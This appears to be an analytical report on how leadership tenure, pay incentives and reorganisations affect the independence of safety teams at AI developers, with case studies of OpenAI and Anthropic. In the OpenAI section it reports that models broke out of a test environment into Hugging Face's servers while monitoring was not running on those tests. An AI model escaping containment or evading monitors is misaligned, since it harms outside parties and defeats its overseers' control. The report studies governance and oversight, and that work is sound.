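# How Leadership Tenure and Performance Incentives Affect the Independence of Safety Functions at AI Developers

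## Independent safety functions and how leaders can weaken them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell access to general-purpose AI models, employ people to work out how those models could cause harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These staff and the committees that weigh their findings form a developer's safety function. They assess a model's dangers and can advise against its release or, in some companies, block it. Large technology companies usually also have an integrity function, which includes ethics and compliance teams and which detects and limits abuse, fraud and unethical conduct inside the company or on its products. Internal audit is a separate function that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors rather than only to management.

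Safety staff at AI developers work for leaders who gain when products ship. A safety team that finds a problem late in development is asking its employer to give up revenue or a lead over a rival. Whether anyone listens depends partly on how independent the team is. A team is independent if it can reach and report unwelcome findings without the people it judges controlling its jobs, pay, budget or information. Changes of leadership, competition and performance targets (measurable goals on which a leader's pay or job depends) could each weaken that independence. There is little direct evidence on AI developers, and it comes mostly from single cases. The evidence from banks, listed firms and public bodies is older and often better measured.

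### The three lines model

Organisations usually describe these functions using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The IIA (2020) issued the model as a revision of the older "three lines of defence" and updated it in 2024. The first line is the managers and staff who make and deliver the product and own the risks it creates. The second line is the specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of running the business and tells the board whether the managers and the risk specialists are doing their jobs.

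Risk specialists are part of management, though from outside they can look like auditors because both criticise. Their advice feeds into management's decisions, so the IIA regards them as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line (the person or body that a function answers to and that decides its appointments, pay and budget). A chief risk officer still helps to run the firm even when reporting directly to the board, which the law sometimes requires, most notably in regulated financial institutions. By contrast, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit work plan and meets the head without management present.

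*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. Directors need the second report because most of them work part-time and otherwise depend for information on the executives they are supposed to oversee.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied this scheme to AI developers, putting research leads and product heads in the first line, risk and legal teams in the second, and internal audit in the third. Safety teams are harder to place. They have the expertise to oversee risk, but Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy staff rarely see themselves as responsible for managing it, and he advised companies against giving them that job. A safety team that builds a model's safeguards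 is also doing first-line work, and if it then judges whether those safeguards suffice, it is reviewing its own work.

Developers' public documents give little evidence of whether their safety functions are independent. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic's framework described a risk officer in any detail, and it left unclear whether the officer makes the decisions or challenges them. The scores cover only the documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse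 than what it publishes.

The three lines model is popular but unproven. Schuett's 2022 paper cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% said their organisation used the model. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics argue that risk specialists gradually adopt the outlook of the profit-seeking colleagues they work alongside, and may not notice that they see only what those colleagues choose to show them. It is safer to treat the model as a description of who reports to whom than as evidence that the arrangement protects anyone.

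### How a leader can weaken a function without abolishing it

A leader who finds a safety team inconvenient can weaken it in ways that attract less attention than closing it. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) help identify these methods because they list both the conditions a board should secure for internal audit and the situations that impair its independence. The middle column below gives typical methods, and the right-hand column gives the corresponding protection for auditors.

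| Means | What a leader can do | Protection for internal audit under the IIA's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Pick a head who will not press objections, or leave the post empty | The board authorises the appointment and names a stand-in if the post falls vacant |
| Dismissal | Remove a head who does press them | The board authorises the removal |
| Pay | Tie bonuses to launches, or hold back a critic's rise | The board gives its views to management |
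| Budget | Cut staff or computing power until the work cannot be done | The board approves the budget, and a cut that deep counts as an impairment |
| Reporting line | Put the function under an executive whose work it judges | The head reports directly to the board, and for administration preferably to the chief executive |
| Access to information | Supply documents late, or keep staff out of systems and meetings | Auditors have unrestricted access to data, records, people and premises |
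| Reorganisation | Narrow the remit, scatter the team among product groups, or load its head with other duties | The board approves the scope, and someone else must audit any activity the head has taken on |

The protection for pay is the weak one in the table. Even for internal auditors, whose profession has considered this problem for decades, the board only contributes to pay decisions that management runs. The standards cover only internal audit, so a safety team at an AI developer has these protections only where the company or the law grants them.

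Leaders can also pressure staff to soften a finding, which the IIA counts as an impairment too. Those staff then know that someone tried to interfere. Most of the methods in the table leave no such witness, because each has an innocent use. Companies reorganise to work faster, for example, and cut budgets in bad years. An outsider who learns that a safety team has a new boss cannot tell from that alone whether the team is weaker or whether anyone meant to weaken it.

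*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a blunt test for anyone who supervises an AI developer, which is to ask who can fire them and who pays their pension. It adds that a power to stop a release is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it. Both tests are sound, but they miss a form of weakness that can arise without any act by the leader. As Schuett points out, a pause in development would cost a company so much that the people judging its safeguards have strong reasons to find them adequate.

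### Tenure cuts both ways

Tenure is how long a person holds a post, and a chief executive's tenure raises different issues from that of a head of safety or audit.

A chief executive who expects to leave soon can collect the reward for a launch and leave the consequences to a successor. By this argument, a company that wants prudence should keep its leaders longer. The opposing argument is that leaders become entrenched, because over the years they choose the deputies, the overseers and often the directors, and end up with few colleagues willing or able to object. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of staying independent in fast-moving, founder-run companies among the obstacles auditors would face there. If entrenchment goes far enough, long-serving leaders no longer face the penalty that was supposed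 to make them careful. Both arguments may apply to the same person at different points in a career.

Turnover among overseers can also weaken a safety function. A departing head of safety takes away knowledge of which warnings management disregarded, which tests are weak, and which director will return a call. The successor has to rebuild this knowledge, and may owe the job to the leader whose decisions need checking. Schuett observes that the value of an audit function depends mainly on the individuals in it, and that trust between auditors and the teams they examine takes time to build. Under the IIA's standards, a new head of audit, a new board chair or a reshuffle of senior management is an occasion to review the terms of audit's independence with the board. Long service can compromise independence too, because overseers can grow fond of the people they oversee. Statistical studies of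 auditors and chief executives have examined this possibility in banks and listed firms.

### Rewards for speed

Performance targets can weaken safety functions in a different way, by drawing effort toward what is measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who therefore drills what the tests cover and spends less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Even a hardworking, honest teacher may do this, because the pay rewards only time spent on tested material.

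In the model, the worker divides effort among tasks. The employer sees a noisy measure of the results and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. The best rate maximises the value of the work, minus the worker's cost of effort, minus the cost of the risk that noisy pay imposes on the worker. With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the solution is:

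α = (b₁ − b₂ × c₁₂ / c₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (c₁₁ − c₁₂² / c₂₂))

Here b₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and b₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The term c₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, while c₁₁ and c₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

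The denominator reflects the older result that noisier measures call for weaker rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom added the subtraction in the numerator. When two tasks compete for the same hours, c₁₂ is positive, so the best reward for the measured task falls, possibly to zero, as the value of the unmeasured task rises. This is true even when the measurement is perfect (σ² = 0).

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider why contracts for home renovation seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the owner, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Their explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and check quality but homeowners cannot, so a homeowner who rewarded punctuality would get worse workmanship. They prove that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured care, the best contract of this type is a flat fee, even for a builder who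 does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some careful work without extra pay for it, which seems reasonable for most safety researchers.

Extending this from builders to AI developers requires only a small inference. Anyone can see whether a model came out on the promised date, but it is much harder to see how thoroughly someone looked for its dangers. A chief executive who gets a large bonus for meeting that date therefore has a reason to skimp on looking for dangers and to set the same priorities for the rest of the company.

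The theory also implies two remedies. Where an employer cannot measure performance well, restrictions such as a compulsory test before release can partly substitute for rewards. The employer can also split the jobs, giving the hard-to-measure tasks to one person with weak incentives and the easily measured ones to another with strong incentives. This is the economic case for a separate safety function whose staff are paid independently of launches. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks cannot be separated, because a worker can always trade attention to detail for speed. Even if a separate team tests the finished model, the engineers who train it still decide how much care to take.

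Competition means that each week spent on such care can put a developer further behind its rivals. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, based on 2024 figures, so a four-week hold for further tests would take up about a quarter of that time. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer, because its rivals would carry on. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest developers said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. They may well be right, but the claim would also suit a leader who simply wanted to keep releasing models.

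### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how tenure and rewards interact. It is not an estimate of anything.

A chief executive is about to release a model when the safety team warns against it. Releasing on time would bring the chief executive a gain of B but raise the probability of a later harm by p. The chief executive would lose L from that harm only if still in post when it happened, which has probability s. A chief executive who considers only these personal gains and losses overrides the warning when B is greater than s × p × L.

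Suppose overriding a safety warning carries a 2% chance (p) of a loss of 100 (L), which a leader bears only if still in the job. The expected loss is 2 for a leader who is certain to stay (s = 1) and 0.6 for one with a 30% chance of staying (s = 0.3). If releasing on time is worth 10 to each of them, both override the warning. If it is worth 1, only the leader who will probably leave overrides it. Longer tenure changes the decision only when the reward is between 0.6 and 2, so it helps in this example only once the reward for speed, whether from a bonus or from winning the race, is small.

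The same calculation can cover the other arguments. Suppose long service has also made the chief executive hard to punish, so that L drops to 40. The expected loss for someone certain to stay is then 0.8, and a reward of 1 is again enough to override the warning. Or suppose L is still 100, but a depleted safety team estimates the added risk at 0.5% instead of 2%. The expected loss is then 0.5, and the chief executive overrides the weakened warning without guilt. The calculation leaves out much, including ordinary scruples. It also counts only the leader's own loss, so harm to others matters only to the extent that courts, boards or public anger make the leader suffer for it.

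### Three views to test

The most pessimistic view is that commercial pressure defeats any internal safety function. Rosenbacke and colleagues lean towards this view when they argue that the capital already committed to AI will keep companies from slowing down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) shares some of this distrust. It argues for outside auditors with deep access to company secrets because self-assessment by companies has a mixed record in many industries. If the pessimistic view is right, we would expect safety teams to be overruled whenever a warning threatens an important launch, whatever their charter says and whoever leads them. A few clear cases of an internal team delaying a valuable product against company leaders' wishes would be strong evidence against this view.

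Others hold that well-protected safety functions can resist pressure from leaders. Schuett, who like Gomez and colleagues wants AI developers to set up internal audit, accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, but treats this as a reason to add outside checks rather than to abandon internal audit. Stelling and colleagues offer some indirect support. A developer that adopted the best governance commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so a typical developer could fill many of its gaps with commitments that others have already made on paper. If this view is right, results should vary with budgets, reporting lines and removal protection (a rule that limits who may dismiss an office-holder and for what reasons). This is hard to test, because the companies most willing to protect a safety team may be the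 ones that would have listened to it anyway.

A third group doubts that separation is the right aim. They argue that safety staff achieve more when they work alongside the researchers, where they learn of problems early and can fix them instead of writing reports. The auditors' own profession gives this view some support. The IIA allows companies to blend the work of managers and risk specialists, and insists that independence does not mean isolation. *New lines*, from the British Chartered IIA, argues that worries about blurring the lines have too often been used to justify reinforcing silos. But integrated safety staff take on the research team's deadlines along with its knowledge, and may depend for promotion on the manager whose release they would have to hold up. Integration also makes a company's motives harder to judge. When a company breaks up a safety team and moves its members into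 research groups, the organisation chart looks the same whether the purpose was to spread their influence or to end it. Outsiders can tell the difference only from what those people went on to do and whether anyone heeded them.

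## OpenAI: a long-serving chief executive and short-lived safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly opened, merged and closed safety teams under the same chief executive, Sam Altman. He co-founded the organisation in 2015 and has run it since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023. Where dates are public, no leader of its main safety teams stayed in the post much longer than two years.

### The board's attempt to remove Altman

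In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company that sold OpenAI's products. Most of the directors had no financial stake in the company, and the board could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. It did so on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who was also chief scientist, lost theirs.

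Accounts differ on how much safety concerns contributed to the chief executive's dismissal. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) accepted that the dispute could have been ordinary corporate politics, but argued that the departure of several safety researchers six months later made this harder to believe. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the episode for the board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

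Whatever their motive, the directors used a power that few overseers have when they dismissed Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. The staff could have taken most of the company's value with them by leaving, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale. Any director who later considers dismissing Altman will know that the first attempt failed.

By September 2026, only two of the nonprofit board's ten members, Altman and D'Angelo, had been on the board in November 2023. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a large customer. Altman has outlasted nearly everyone who once oversaw him, which partly fits the argument that long-serving leaders become entrenched.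 But he did not simply pick the new board, which began as a compromise between the two sides during the 2023 crisis.

### Five teams and their heads

OpenAI's Superalignment team researched how to control AI systems more capable than people. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, among staff and the public. Preparedness assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and Safety Systems works to make models safe to release.

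| Team | Heads | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 months |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Start unclear; ended October 2024 | Unknown |
| Mission Alignment | Josh Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | About 16 months |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Late 2023 to July 2026, though OpenAI denies that it has ended | About 32 months, if it has ended |
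| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain (interim head from July 2026) | 2023 onwards | About three years so far |

Preparedness changed heads fastest. Mądry, an MIT professor, led it for less than a year before OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Candela, lasted about eight months. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that he had stepped down to become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications, which he described as a return to hands-on work after years of management. OpenAI announced neither change at the time. After Candela left the role, the team had no publicly named head for about ten months. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 and hired Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic in February 2026.

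A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Outsiders can't check this anonymous remark, but the turnover is well documented. In May 2024 OpenAI put five senior employees on a new board-level safety committee. Within a year three of them (Mądry, Weng and John Schulman, who led alignment research) had left the company or moved to other work.

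### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how these teams' findings are supposed to inform decisions. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each capability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required the company to halt development of any such model until it had.

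Staff test a model against these thresholds and pass the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

"Leadership" here means the chief executive or a designee. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, so Altman or his delegate can choose the advisers and overrule their advice. In the IIA's terms, the advisory group belongs to the second line and lacks the protections of internal audit.

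In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had brought all safety governance under the advisory group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. The group's leadership rotates on one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes it harder for a chair to grow too close to the people whose work the group reviews, but it also leaves little time to learn which assurances to distrust. A chair who will need another job at the company within a year also has a reason not to make enemies. Fixed terms protect judges because they are hard to remove early. Nothing public suggests that the advisory group's members have similar protection, and the framework does not name them.

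### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The board committee has gained independence since OpenAI created it in May 2024. At first its members included Altman, other directors and the five senior employees, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The board also gave it authority to oversee safety and security in the development and release of models.

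In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) set the committee's position in the new structure:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The agreement describes this as a continuation of existing practice.
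- It can halt a release even if the model is within the permitted risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend that board's meetings and receives its papers.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

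The committee therefore kept its powers after the restructuring, although some critics had feared it would lose them. If anything, the duty to give notice makes it harder for the company to weaken the committee quietly.

The committee also appears to have used its powers. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter said that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. By the test Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the committee's power to stop a release is now more than a claim. But Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, so we can't tell from his testimony what would happen if Altman badly wanted to release a model that the committee wanted to hold.

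The committee's independence also has clear limits. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that its part-time directors have any dedicated staff, so the committee probably relies on the company for most of its information. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sits on the company's board. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with one of the campaign's lawyers, the committee had four members after the restructuring, so three of the four also had duties to the company. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a condition that, within a year, a second director should serve only the nonprofit. By September 2026, with about a month left, OpenAI had not named one.

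That month Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman to ask when the committee had learned of a series of security breaches by OpenAI's models, and whether the board or the company had ever rejected the committee's recommendations. The answers would be better evidence of the committee's independence than its formal powers are.

### The reorganisation of 2026

The most serious of those breaches came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff at the time. On 10 July *Wired* reported that Heidecke was leaving after about two years as head of Safety Systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo from the chief research officer, Mark Chen, telling staff that the safety teams would now report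 to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

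In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now lead the work on each type of risk, but the accounts differ on whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. The independence of the work depends less on the name than on whether someone still combines the findings and can take them to the company's leaders. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. By OpenAI's account, Jain has it, although she also runs the rest of safety. The arrangement may not be very new, since OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025, more than a year before the supposed break-up, that preparedness work was "distributed across multiple teams".

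The framework stayed in use. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It had still not added safeguards for that level to the framework, which it had last updated in April 2025 and had promised to review at least once a year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. The company could argue that the stricter security rules it announced in August met the requirement to specify safeguards first. Not For Private Gain called those measures improvised.

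### What departing staff said

Jan Leike resigned in open protest in May 2024. When OpenAI created the Superalignment team, it had publicly pledged a fifth of the company's computing resources to the team, which needed the computing power to run experiments on large models. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* later reported that the team never received the computing resources it was promised.

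Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI was less apologetic the next month, after current and former employees published a letter calling for better whistleblower protection. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record. The company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new Safety and Security Committee, which still included Altman.

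Later complaints concerned launch schedules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, though a spokesperson suggested this was not a fair description. That same month the company released its GPT-4.1 model without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had earlier released a research tool, Deep Research, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report.

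David Robinson, who led the writing of 12 OpenAI launch reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that the company's culture was broken. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) gives his tenure as three and a half years. If the 12 launches were evenly spaced, there was one every three and a half months, close to the 110 days between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite for the industry. Robinson wrote that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error, and doubted that new rules alone would achieve this.

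Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, watching for problems and then fixing them. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Altman has long defended the practice, arguing that public use reveals flaws early, while they are easier to correct. Both men could be right about different periods, since learning from failures is sensible only while the failures are small.

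Leike led a separate research team, and Robinson worked on launches. They left more than two years apart, after different reorganisations, and both described a company that put products first. This suggests that the pressure to do so does not come mainly from how the company is organised. But these are the accounts of two people who were unhappy enough to leave, and those who stayed may see things differently.

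### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called the violations a breach of trust, said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and gave no further details.

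The researchers disputed this in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

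The dismissals and the stated reason for them are documented, but the real reason is disputed, and there are some grounds for suspicion. Blumenthal's letter, sent about three weeks before the first reports of the dismissals, cited a post by Korbak when it criticised Astra for being harder to monitor. It also cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had let the outside investigators see only a single week of data. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking information. By his account, managers told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not also sent the board a memo about poor security.

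None of this proves retaliation. AI developers hold secrets that criminals and foreign governments want to steal, so they must be able to dismiss employees who are careless with them, including safety researchers. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches in other departments.

The dismissals could weaken the safety function even if OpenAI is telling the truth. Its managers had an interest in what METR found, and they also decided whether an employee had told METR too much. The next researcher to deal with an outside investigator will probably be more cautious. The three dismissed employees warned of this effect on their former colleagues, and similar concerns prompted a proposal to protect OpenAI's safety staff from removal in the way some independent public officials are protected.

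### Other reasons for leaving

People often leave fast-growing technology companies. Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, so a safety head who stays two years may not be unusual there. Many executives with no safety role have also left, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in 2024.

Outside opportunities explain some of the moves. Weng joined Murati's new company, Thinking Machines, as did Schulman after six months at Anthropic. Sutskever started his own company. Experienced AI researchers were in high demand during these years, and a safety researcher who had no quarrel with OpenAI could often earn more elsewhere.

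Salib considered several innocent explanations for the 2024 departures and rejected them. He argued that OpenAI was the best place in the world to work on the safety of advanced AI, so people who cared about that work would leave only if the company had stopped supporting it. Leike's move to Anthropic to do much the same work weakens this argument, since he needed only to believe that safety research would go better there. Still, a company has a problem with its safety function if its safety researchers leave for a rival because they expect more support there.

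Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left (Fortune, 2024). The departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers over the same months is not public, so it is hard to tell whether safety staff left at an unusual rate. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign away their right to criticise it, under threat of losing shares that could be worth millions of dollars, so the silence of most of those who left does not imply that they were content.

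I think ordinary turnover explains many of these exits but not the protests, which came from people who could have left quietly.

### Does safety work better inside research?

OpenAI makes its clearest case for building safety into model development in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its account of what it changed after the Hugging Face break-in. The company argues that capable models are now dangerous during training and testing, so safeguards have to apply at every stage, not only before release.

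The break-in supports this, because the models involved were still being tested and a team that checked only finished products would have come too late. OpenAI already had software to monitor its models, but had not applied it to every training run and test in which models used tools, and it was not running on the tests from which these models escaped. Fixing this meant rebuilding the systems researchers use to train models, which safety staff could hardly have done from a separate department.

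Integrated safety work may also get resources more easily. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. The Superalignment team reportedly never received the 20% of the company's computing resources it was promised. The two percentages measure different things, but a difference in access to resources is plausible. Managers can put off a research team's request for computing power indefinitely, whereas they must allocate computing power for monitoring if a training run cannot start without it.

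OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Under its new rules, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams together, and they are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports using a fixed rule like this when an employer cannot measure how careful its staff are, because the rule leaves less to the judgement of people with a deadline.

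The weeks before the break-in are harder to reconcile with the company's case. On 27 June the staff handling the problem connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Someone with no stake in finishing the tests might have stopped them in June. But OpenAI made these decisions before the merger of 10 July, when it still had separate safety teams, and those teams did not prevent the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone consulted them.

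The August pauses are also weak evidence of an effective safety function. They came after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and the story was public, when almost any company would have slowed down.

OpenAI makes a good argument for having safety staff work closely with researchers, but not for making them answer to a research executive. Internal auditors work every day among the people they examine and still report to the board, and OpenAI could in principle have done something similar. It changed the reporting line at the same time as it brought the work closer together, and the benefits it describes come only from the closer work.

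The following evidence would help to tell successful integration from a loss of independence.

| Evidence | Successful integration | Loss of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Some of it is costly to follow, and leadership usually follows it | Leadership rejects costly advice, or the group stops giving any |
| Delays to releases | Some follow from internal tests alone, even when a rival is about to launch | They happen only after an incident becomes public |
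| Pay and promotion of safety staff | Someone outside research has a say | Research managers decide, partly on whether models ship on time |
| Access to the board committee | Safety staff can approach it directly, and it hears of incidents within days | Information reaches it only through the executives responsible |
| Staff who object | They stay and advance about as often as their colleagues | They leave or change jobs more often |

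The public has little or no evidence for most of these rows. There is some evidence about delays, but the two that Kolter described came before the merger, so they cannot show how the new structure works. A better test is OpenAI's cancellation of a model in the autumn of 2026 because of safety problems found in testing, although outside scrutiny was intense by then. If safety staff asked for it and Glaese or Altman agreed against the wishes of the product teams, it would be the strongest evidence yet for OpenAI's side of the argument.

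## Anthropic: founder control, a trust and a rewritten safety policy

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the same people still run it. Dario Amodei has been chief executive throughout. His sister, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board, so a relative and fellow executive leads the board's supervision of him. The main formal check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board.

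The trust now works in a company with public shareholders. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The sale introduced a new voting structure that gave the founders more power and employees a formal say for the first time.

### How the trust works

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and directors who displease them can lose their seats. In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company presents the trust as a way to loosen that tie, so that most directors owe their seats to people who gain nothing when the share price rises. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, sets out the current rules from the final prospectus:

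1. The trustees choose one another. Sitting trustees fill a vacancy by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the company's board.
2. Each trustee serves for one year and may serve again any number of times.
3. The trust elects four of the seven directors. One of the four seats also requires a further approval.
4. The board oversees the chief executive and the other managers.

The trust gained the right to elect four directors only in February 2026. It can also remove them, using a share called Class T that carries no claim on profits. The founders helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a law professor says this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

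Trustees do not decide whether Anthropic releases a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trust acts through the directors it elects.

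To use that influence, trustees need to know what the company is planning. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify them before taking certain actions, including handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. *The Filing*, a post on the pseudonymous blog thesythesis.ai, adds that trustees can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive safety briefings. Such powers would make trustees less dependent on what executives choose to tell them.

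The trustees' terms of service only partly protect their independence. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares. No executive can dismiss them, but a trustee who annoys the other trustees can presumably lose a well-paid post at the end of any year. A long fixed term would give them more security.

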